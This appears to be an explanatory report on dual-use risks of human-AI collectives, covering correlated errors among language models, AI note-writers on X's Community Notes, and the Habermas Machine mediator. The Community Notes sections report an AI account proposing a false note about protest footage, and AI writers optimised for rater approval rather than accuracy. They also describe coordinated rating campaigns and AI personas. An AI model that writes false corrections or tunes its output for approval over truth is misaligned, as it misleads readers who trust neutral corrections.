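# Dual-Use Risks and Governance of Large Human-AI Collectives

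## What a human-AI collective is and what makes it dual-use

A human-AI collective consists of many people and AI systems whose contributions feed into joint judgements or actions. A voting rule, a market, a platform, or an organisation with managers combines these contributions. Examples include volunteers and language models that together write and rate fact-checks on a social network, a forecasting site where automated forecasters compete with human ones, and a company in which a small staff directs thousands of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools or accounts. Some collectives correct false claims or find faults in software before criminals do, while others with much the same parts run propaganda or break into computers.

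Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or make judgments better than its members could alone. Some collectives lack it, such as a committee that does worse than its best member.

*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024), a review of the field, describes two ways a group can produce a joint result. In the first, known as the "wisdom of crowds", members form their judgements separately and an aggregation rule combines them, for instance by averaging estimates or counting votes. In the second, members talk, divide the work and adjust to what the others are doing, as a surgical team does. Cui and Yasseri reserve the term "collective intelligence" for groups that interact, but acknowledge that the literature disagrees about the boundary. Most large collectives have features of both. In a prediction market, for example, people bet on future events and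 the price serves as the group's forecast. Traders decide for themselves, but they all watch the same price. The distinction still matters because an average fails when the judgements behind it share an error, whereas a team can also fail because one member talks over the rest.

### The general factor in small groups

The best-known evidence that interacting groups have an intelligence of their own comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave each group a mixed set of tasks, among them visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities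 behind many correlated scores, turns that tendency into a single number, general intelligence. The groups produced much the same picture. One factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, against 18% and 20% for the next factor. (The shares fall to 31% and 35% when the analysis counts only variance that the tasks have in common.)

In the first study, a group's score on this factor predicted how well it then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The average intelligence of its members did not significantly predict this. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes and when speaking turns were evenly spread.

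The finding became famous, but later analyses challenged it. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and called the support "generally weak". The factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks, and they suspected that participants who made no effort had inflated the correlation. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed every replication they could find. All attempts by independent authors had failed at least partly, while all attempts by teams with ties to Woolley had succeeded. One of the successes, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, had reported that the factor explained 49% of the variance in performance for groups that met face to face and 41% for groups that worked by text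 chat. Across eight samples, Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on later tasks, half the figure from the first study in the original paper. Most of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

Newer work has moved away from a single factor. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) found two factors in a sample of 85 students. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) pooled data from 1,356 groups and favours a hierarchy with separate components for memory, attention and reasoning. Woolley is an author of the second paper, so the two camps may be closer than they were. The 43% figure probably overstates how much one number can tell us about a group. Nearly all of this evidence comes from groups of two to six people who worked together for an hour or two, and such groups are very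 different from a platform with a million users and an unknown number of bots.

### Why numbers help, and when they stop helping

For groups that only average, the theory is firmer, because part of it is plain arithmetic. Scott Page, who studies complex systems, set out the central identity in *The Difference* (2007) as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the members' guesses

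Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. The mean guess is 105, and each guess is 25 away from it, so the variance is 625. The theorem gives the mean a squared error of 650 − 625 = 25, which matches its miss of 5. If the two people instead guess 120 and 130, their individual errors are the same size as before, but both guesses are too high. The variance falls to 25 and the mean's squared error rises to 625, so the mean misses by 25, while the better guesser misses by only 20. The mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, but whether the mean beats the best member depends on the errors falling on opposite sides of the true value.

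The theorem describes one question after the answer is in. To know what to expect from a crowd over many questions, one needs the correlation of its members' errors. Call the number of contributors n and the average correlation between their errors r, and suppose that all of them are about equally noisy. The variance of their average error is then the variance of a single contributor's error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If r is zero, this shrinks in proportion to n. If r is one, it never shrinks at all. Setting it equal to the variance that a smaller, fully independent group would have gives the size of that group, the effective number of contributors:

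effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for people sampled in clusters, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives it for voting agents. For 1,000 contributors with r = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8, so they are equivalent to 4.98 independent contributors. The first ten would be equivalent to 3.6, and the first hundred to 4.8. However large n becomes, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is five here. Halving the correlation to 0.1 would nearly double the effective number, while recruiting another million people would barely change it.

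A correlation of 0.2 between people's errors is a fair guess, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Language models' errors are much more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, regardless of who made them, which is more worrying because it suggests that better models bring less variety.

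Several later studies measured the correlation directly, on different tasks. Spiro put 568 settled forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers, and compared small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns rough numerical estimates, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) concerns copies of one model that trade with each other.

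| Study | Contributors | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges from five small open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
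| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | 3 older models from three companies | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) |

The studies define error differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the direction is clear enough. Asking the best models from three companies yields the equivalent of less than one and a half independent opinions.

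The effective number measures how much members' errors overlap and leaves out how good the members are, so it does not reliably predict accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues mixed leading and small models into a panel of eleven, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives a subtler reason with a toy case. In 20% of cases, all agents copy one common signal, and in the rest they judge independently. The correlation is 0.2 and the effective number can never exceed five, but in the 80% of cases where votes are independent, adding agents still makes the majority more reliable.

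Even so, the practical results for AI panels are mostly poor. Kohli's nine models reached 72.0% by majority vote, while the best single model reached 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

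Other evidence shows that models can be independent of each other. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that trained aggregation rules beat every individual model on 94 forecasting questions that postdated the models' training. The rules did this by exploiting the differences between the models' errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated (0.12) over 62 tasks, while the other models correlated with each other at 0.90. But a collective's designer has to measure independence on the task at hand rather than assume it because the models come from different brands.

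### Adding people to AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the largest early test of whether people and machines can supply the variety each other lacks. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

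The average combines two opposite results. Working together beat both the people and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (a gain of 0.46), but adding a person worsened the result when the AI was better (a loss of 0.54). A plausible explanation is that people who know a task well can also tell when to overrule the AI. Combinations showed losses in decision tasks and did relatively better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, although few experiments covered creation tasks.

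Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and they typically paired one person with one system. The comparison with the best member remains more relevant than the exact numbers. Kohli's panel, which included no people, shows the same pattern, beating its average member and roughly tying with its best. There are more hopeful results, but some have weak support. Brookings' *The most important question when designing AI* (2024) describes work by Samuel Westby and Christoph Riedl in which AI "digital twins" of team members, working from the team's chat logs, outperformed the human teams by 11%, but this was a simulation, and no live team received the help.

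### Why the capacity is dual-use

A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends, so that restricting the harm can also reduce the benefit. Schemes for scoring dual-use risk add detail to this definition, but the dilemma comes from that tradeoff, because a ban would be enough if it sacrificed no benefit.

In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) make the most ambitious case for the benefits of collective intelligence. They argue that pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI have little in common technically, but the outcome in each case depends on whether groups of people notice the threat, agree on what to do and adapt when the plan fails. Better collective intelligence would therefore protect against all of them, as well as threats that nobody has thought of. They compare it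 to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps the walker balance whether the disturbance is a gust of wind or a shake of the body. Their examples include forecasting tournaments and a contest in which a team recruited strangers online and located ten weather balloons across the United States within nine hours.

Emily Dardaman, who has studied human-AI teams at the BCG Henderson Institute, a business think tank, calls collective intelligence itself a dual-use technology in her blog post *Good futurism, bad futurism*. Her reason is that the problem a crowd is solving may be "how to overwhelm your defenses". She makes the point briefly and without data, observing only that any population has some antisocial members and that open tools reach them too.

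Yang and Sandberg's own examples bear her out. They note that experiments like the balloon hunt have found particular people anywhere in the world in under twelve hours, and suggest using the method to trace carriers of a disease. A secret police force could use the same method to trace dissidents. They also cite an experiment in which a committed minority of about 25% tipped a whole group's convention. They take this to show how a few worried scientists can alert the world, but someone who can create accounts by the thousand could use the 25% figure as a target. Their argument holds only for a collective whose members want to avoid the catastrophe.

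Correlated error harms some uses of a collective more than others. Shared mistakes fully affect a crowd that must settle on one answer, such as a jury or a panel of fact-checkers, but matter less when a crowd can test what it finds. In the Colombian law study, the majority vote reached 84.3%, but with an easy way to check each answer, the group could have reached 98.4%. Software flaws can be checked this way because an attempted break-in either works or fails, and finding them helps both defenders and attackers. Flooding a debate with messages requires hardly any independent judgement. Correlated error therefore limits the benefit of adding members most in the uses where society most wants a crowd to be wise.

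### Three routes to harm

The most familiar risk is deliberate misuse, in which someone builds a collective for a harmful purpose or takes over one that had a good purpose. This kind of harm has a culprit, whom laws or access controls can in principle stop.

Interaction between members can also cause harm that none of them intends. Agents can copy each other's mistakes, traders can follow a price that other traders moved by accident, and a vote can combine individually consistent views into an inconsistent collective one. Each member may still pass every test on its own. Yang and Sandberg report that even among people, communication sometimes helps a group deliberate and sometimes destroys the independent information it had.

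The slowest route is a gradual loss of human influence, in which people keep their formal roles but decide less and less, because the machines' contributions outnumber theirs or because deferring saves time. Spiro looked for an early sign of this in 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but there was no distinct effect once the analysis accounted for both the human forecasts and the model predictions moving towards the truth. This is mildly reassuring, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually hard to sway.

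The routes can run together, as when an attacker exploits agents that trust each other too readily. Five questions help to tell them apart in a particular collective, and the answers also point to its levers, the features of design, law or oversight that someone could change:

1. Who may take part? Open membership brings in variety, and it also lets one operator enter as a thousand personas, online identities that an AI system runs and presents as people.
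2. How does the collective combine contributions? The same members can produce a sound judgement under one rule and a stampede under another.
3. What can it act on? A forecast that a minister may ignore is a smaller hazard than an agent with a bank account or access to a power grid.
4. Who watches it? Harm through interaction shows up in the traffic between members, so an observer who sees only single members will miss it.
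5. Who answers for it? When ten thousand contributions lead to one injury, each contributor can point to the others, unless someone has accepted responsibility for the whole.

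## Community Notes, where AI writes and people judge

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm then selects notes for public display if people with opposing views find them helpful. X began the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. AI systems began writing notes in September 2025 and by May 2026 were producing about half of those on display, but only people may rate notes. The dual-use question is how much protection human rating provides when AI does much of the writing.

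*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the system, cites research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once a note appeared. It also cites a review of notes on Covid-19 vaccines, which found 97% of the notes it examined entirely accurate. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States when it did so. Anyone who could steer the notes would influence what millions of readers take to be neutral corrections.

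### From proposal to display

A new contributor starts by rating other people's notes and earns the right to write notes by rating well. Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0, and they can tick reasons such as "cites good sources" or "note not needed". In practice a note needs about five ratings before the algorithm can reject it and about ten before it can appear in public. Until then its status is "Needs More Ratings", and most notes never leave it.

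The algorithm does not count votes. It uses bridging, which means ranking content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other. The core of it is a model that predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The global mean is the general level of ratings, and the rater intercept captures how generous a rater is. The rater factor places the rater on a scale of viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings alone. In practice, the scale runs from left (negative) to right (positive). The note factor measures how far the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for these other terms, and the algorithm uses it to decide whether to display the note. According to X's ranking guide, the standard threshold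 for display is 0.40, with some further conditions.

Suppose the global mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and twelve left-leaning raters (factor −1) and four right-leaning raters (factor +1) rate two notes. Nine left-leaning and three right-leaning raters rate Note A helpful, and the rest rate it not helpful. All twelve left-leaning raters rate Note B helpful, and all four right-leaning raters rate it not helpful. Each note gets 12 helpful ratings out of 16, an average of 0.75.

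For Note A, both sides average 0.75, so the note factor is zero and the intercept is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. This is above the 0.40 threshold, so the note appears. For Note B, the model has to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right. A note factor of −0.5 and an intercept of 0.3 do this exactly, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. That intercept is below 0.40, so the note stays hidden. In effect, the intercept reflects the average rating the note would have had with equal numbers of raters on each side.

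The full calculation also includes a penalty that pulls every note's intercept towards zero. A note with many ratings can overcome this pull, but a note with few ratings gets a lower score than its raters' opinions alone would give it. This matters a good deal when comparing AI notes with human ones.

### How AI writers earn their place

X opened the programme to outside developers in the summer of 2025, and the first AI writer started on 2 September. Analytics India Magazine reported that, from the beginning, AI writers could propose notes but not rate those of others. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can register an AI writer, provided the account is not already a contributor.

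Miller and colleagues describe three checks on a new writer's latest 50 notes. At least 95% must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. The third check uses a small language model, ClaimOpinion, to estimate from past ratings whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun this process, 32 had gone on to publish notes for rating, and 19 were still active.

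Once admitted, an AI writer has a daily quota that depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all the notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average about 1.4% by a similar measure (10.4% helpful minus 9.0% not helpful), so an AI writer has to do far better than the typical volunteer to work at scale. Better results also give a writer access to larger feeds of posts. The smallest feed holds about 430 posts a day that several users have flagged, and the largest holds about 24,000, many with only a faint signal that anything is wrong.

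The platform team runs the biggest AI writer, Community Writer. It operates several accounts and uses the same public interface as other AI writers, with the same quotas. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, two versions of the language model Grok draft notes, and a set of filters discards most of the drafts. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The writer drafted notes on 76,787 of them, submitted notes on 8,981 and had notes displayed on 946. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

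This process reduces the demand on volunteer raters' attention, the scarcest resource in the system. In June the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using 22% of the ratings.

### Why two good studies seem to disagree

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* is the largest outside comparison of AI and human notes. R Street, an American think tank that favours light regulation, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. AI notes were displayed at twice the rate of human notes. Among notes rated either helpful or unhelpful, 88.8% of the AI notes were rated helpful, against 68.5% of the human ones.

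Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one model to search the web and X and another, GPT-5-mini, to draft notes. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with the 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts. In this study, the human notes were more likely to be displayed.

| | R Street Institute | Li and Bakker |
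|---|---|---|
| AI notes displayed | 18.0% | 13.07% |
| Human notes displayed | 8.9% | 18.02% |
| AI notes rejected | 2.3% | 1.12% |
| Human notes rejected | 4.1% | 4.13% |
| Human notes in the comparison | Notes on any post | Notes on posts the AI writer also covered |

The studies disagree mostly about the human display rate, which is twice as high in Li and Bakker's study as in R Street's. R Street counted everything volunteers wrote, including notes on obscure posts that few raters would see. About 18% of its human notes also argued that a post was *not* misleading. None of the AI notes did, although X's developer documentation lists that option. Li and Bakker's posts had already drawn enough flags from users to enter the AI feed, so the people who wrote notes on them had a larger audience. R Street's result therefore partly reflects which posts AI writers work on, as well as how well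 they write.

The AI notes in the field experiment were also at a disadvantage because the AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, whereas people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the penalty described above lowers scores based on few ratings.

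To equalise exposure, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a given post, which left 13,721 ratings on 1,674 notes, and ran the scoring algorithm again. The AI notes now scored slightly higher on average than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18), a statistically significant difference. The algorithm would have displayed 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54.4% of the rest.

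The advantage also varied with raters' politics. In the analysis that sorts raters into three groups, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on the 0-to-1 rating scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. This is still acceptable under a bridging rule, because right-leaning raters liked the AI notes no less than the human ones. But it weakens the claim that AI notes are especially good at appealing to raters across political lines.

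Notes that people and AI write together have so far worked less well. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examined all 19,146 versions up to May. Revision improved the notes, most of all when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim, but they were still displayed less often than notes by people alone or AI alone. Each revision counts as a new note and needs its own ratings, and the 211,850 ratings and suggestions come to about 11 per version, barely above the practical minimum for display. Collaborative Notes did add coverage, since they were mostly on posts that no one else had written a note for.

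### Who writes the notes

A few AI accounts quickly came to write a large share of visible notes. In November 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, counted eight AI accounts that wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Using data to March 2026, R Street projected that AI might write 10 to 20% of all notes by the middle of the year. Indicator, a news outlet covering online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. A public tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows a peak of 58.84% on 5 May, though its figure includes Collaborative Notes.

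Indicator described these writers as anonymous bots run by a few hobbyists and researchers. Some operators are open about their work. One of them, nathanpmyoung, reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that readers had seen his notes over 700,000 times in three weeks. But if the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes in June, as the platform team's paper reports, then power over what gets written is concentrated mainly in the company that owns the platform, and some of Indicator's eight accounts were very probably the company's own.

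This reduces the anonymity, since the team has published its code, its prompts and a list of the accounts it has used. It also creates a conflict of interest that scattered hobbyists would not have. The company's models select the posts, draft the notes and filter the drafts, so a blind spot in Grok could affect half of all corrections on the site. These correlated errors would be hard to notice because most of them would be missing notes.

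Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and one of the paper's authors, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". According to the paper, users' requests determine which posts enter the feeds, people decide what appears, and volunteers can write about any post they like. These replies address the fear that false notes will be forced on readers fairly well, but they do much less to address the fear that some posts will selectively be left without notes. Volunteers can fill a gap only if they notice it and still want to write.

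No study has documented a political slant that an operator introduced on purpose, but the concentration and the resulting dependence on a few operators are well documented. If the Community Writer had stopped in June, the number of displayed notes would have fallen by half, at least until others stepped in.

### Approval and truth

AI writers on X are trained and screened for people's approval at nearly every stage. ClaimOpinion learned from raters' reactions, one of the Community Writer's two Grok versions had extra training on what people had found helpful, and a filter predicts whether a draft will be shown. The deletion model then withdraws notes that early raters dislike. Some steps check evidence, such as a filter that compares screenshots of the cited source with the images in the post. But the system as a whole maximises the number of notes that people on both sides rate as helpful.

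Approval and accuracy usually go together, because raters reward good sources. But raters can approve a false note if both sides share the mistake, or block a true one if one side rejects it. R Street describes a second check in the algorithm that holds back notes whose support comes mainly from one side, even when most raters approve, and concludes that corrections on war and politics are the least likely to reach readers. An AI writer that learns from approval will learn to avoid these subjects, or to phrase notes so mildly that nobody objects.

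R Street's own figures suggest that this has not happened on a large scale. On politics, 15.8% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 5.7% of human notes. The same data suggest a different weakness, which is that AI writers correct posts that don't need it. Raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker found a similar gap. In one of R Street's examples, an AI writer correctly traced the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

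The studies, including the platform team's, did not have experts check whether the notes were true. The closest evidence again comes from raters. Li and Bakker found that people who rated a note as less than fully helpful called AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%, not a significant difference), but complained less about bias and bad sources in the AI notes. The AI notes therefore seem better presented but not clearly more accurate.

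The best-documented harm from an AI note came from one that raters never approved. In October 2025 an AI account proposed a note falsely claiming that a new MSNBC video of large "No Kings" protest crowds in Boston dated from 2017. Contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, and the episode led to public accusations that MSNBC had manipulated its footage. CJR also found AI drafts written as if Donald Trump were no longer president, which raters stopped. In all these cases human rating worked as designed and kept the notes from being shown publicly, but it could not protect against someone treating a proposed note as an approved one.

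### Coordinated raters

In the two-note example, the bridging rule stops one organised side from pushing its own note through, but it lets a side veto a note that would otherwise have bridged. A thousand more left-leaning supporters would not lift Note B above 0.30, because the model already predicts their support. But if four more right-leaning raters mark Note A as not helpful, the average on the right drops from 0.75 to 0.375 and the intercept drops from 0.55 to about 0.36, which is below the threshold.

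CJR has documented attempts to do this. An account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account's operator then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it lost its "helpful" status. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other. Ratings also shift for ordinary reasons, so the timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the reversal, but given the arithmetic, a veto of this kind is to be expected.

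Promoting a false note takes more preparation because it requires accounts whose rating history places them on the opposite side. In the example, four such accounts marking Note B as helpful would raise its intercept to 0.55. Building those histories by hand is tedious, but AI personas could make it easy, so the later discussions of influence campaigns and proof of personhood are relevant to Community Notes. The known cases involve human followers, and no source documents a campaign of AI raters on X.

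*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) identifies a related weakness. Once the model has accounted for ideology, a careful rater and a careless one have equal influence over the note intercept. The paper proposes a model that also accounts for rater quality, so that the system needs fewer ratings and is harder to manipulate. This would create a new vulnerability, since an attacker could try to build a good reputation first and exploit it later.

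### Whether human writers are leaving

R Street found no sign that human writers had left in large numbers by March 2026. People wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout, and AI notes were in addition to these. But AI wrote only 12.7% of notes that March, and the rapid growth in AI notes came afterwards.

Later figures are less reassuring. Miller and colleagues call AI writing additive, and report that the daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. At that rate of growth, the number of helpful human notes would have held steady only if AI wrote about 46% of the new total. The Community Writer alone wrote 52% in June. If it kept that share until September, helpful human notes must have fallen by at least a tenth.

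That rough estimate does not show that people quit. A human note can also fail because an AI note was written earlier, and the Community Writer's note came first on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI notes, and they infer that people saw no need to write another. Some volunteers may have been satisfied, while others may have concluded that they could no longer write fast enough to compete, and the data fit both explanations. On 30% of posts with a displayed note, no AI had proposed one, so human writers still covered posts that the AI writers missed.

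Losing human writers would matter mainly because it could reduce rating, though this is still a forecast. According to R Street, the only meaningful reward X offers raters is the chance to earn the right to write notes. If AI writers take most of the worthwhile posts, that reward would lose value, and people could rate less just as there are more AI notes to rate.

### How well the levers work

Human-only rating is the most important of the four levers here. It stopped bad drafts, and it prevents even a very productive AI writer from publishing by volume alone. But human raters have limited capacity, so R Street proposes adding AI raters to help with the backlog, labelled as such and given less weight than people. This would still be risky, because leading models share many errors and an AI rater could approve the same mistakes that an AI writer makes. Human control is also limited because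 people rate only the notes that models have already screened for likely approval. In the largest feed, the Community Writer's filters let through only about 12% of the posts for which it had drafted a note.

Earned admission keeps out spam and broken links, and the quota removes the incentive to mass-produce poor notes. But the admission checks do not test whether notes are true or limit how many accounts one operator may run. A cap per operator would address concentration more directly than a cap per account, but X would have to know who the operators are, and its own writer would be the first to hit the limit.

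Open data and code have done more than any other measure to make the system accountable. X publishes the ranking algorithm along with the notes and ratings behind it, and nearly every finding above comes from those files. Indicator could expose the concentration because anyone can count each account's notes. However, the files identify contributors only by pseudonyms and don't show how many people saw each post. Attackers can also learn from the published code exactly what score to aim for, but researchers need the same openness to detect manipulation.

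Outside accuracy checks are the least developed safeguard. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) reports that professional fact-checkers think community systems can cover more claims and surface new ones early. But they complained of uneven quality, possible bias and slow publication, and wanted human review and outside oversight of the AI features. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes already rely on professional fact-checks, especially when a post repeats a known falsehood. AI writers depend on them too. In Li and Bakker's experiment, 3.9% of AI notes cited the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. If platforms treat community notes as a reason to stop paying for professional checks, they may weaken the sources that human and AI writers both rely on.

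A regular audit would take comparatively little work. If about 3% of displayed notes contained an error, independent checkers could estimate that share to within about two percentage points from a random sample of 400. They could draw the sample from the public files without X's permission and report results for AI and human notes separately. They could also examine a sample of misleading posts that received no note, because raters would have the most trouble noticing a dominant writer's influence there.

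## Public deliberation with an AI mediator

In public deliberation, where people exchange reasons before making a collective decision, an AI system can draft a statement of the group's views. Governments already convene citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss an issue and make recommendations. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) states that these assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members because facilitators, venues and participants' time are expensive. A language model can read thousands of opinions in minutes, so a whole town could take part. But the model's operator would also gain considerable influence over what the town appears to want.

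The main test case is the Habermas Machine, built by a team mostly at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

### From opinions to a group statement

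Participants, usually in groups of five, each privately write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other. A language model uses the paragraphs to draft 16 candidate "group statements". A second, smaller model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options two at a time, and returns the winner before any participant has voted.

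In the experiments, people then ranked several of these winners themselves, and the same rule picked one. They wrote criticisms of it, the machine produced revised statements in response, and people ranked those too. The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after this second ranking, which took about 15 minutes per question in total.

Suppose nine people discuss a bus lane. Statement A is for a rush-hour lane only, B is for an all-day lane, and C is for more buses and no lane.

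| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another one. The Schulze method resolves this by looking at chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, measured by the number of people on the winning side. A beats B directly with a strength of 6. B can reach A only through C, with victories of 7 and 5, so that chain has a strength of 5, and A ranks above B. A reaches C through B with a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5. A therefore wins. (With three statements and only five people, a cycle like this would end in a tie.)

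The method also handles near-identical drafts, which language models readily produce. If the drafts included two versions of A, A's four supporters could split between the two, and B could win a simple count of first choices with three votes. Under the Schulze method, one version of A would still win.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed its statements more strongly after the analysis adjusted for length.

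The human mediators were not professionals, however, and the comparison included no round of criticism and revision. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The more useful result is that the machine wrote statements in seconds, while people took several minutes.

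Participants' criticisms improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. A test with another 50 groups checked whether participants simply favoured a text they had worked on. These groups ranked statements that used their criticisms above statements that ignored them.

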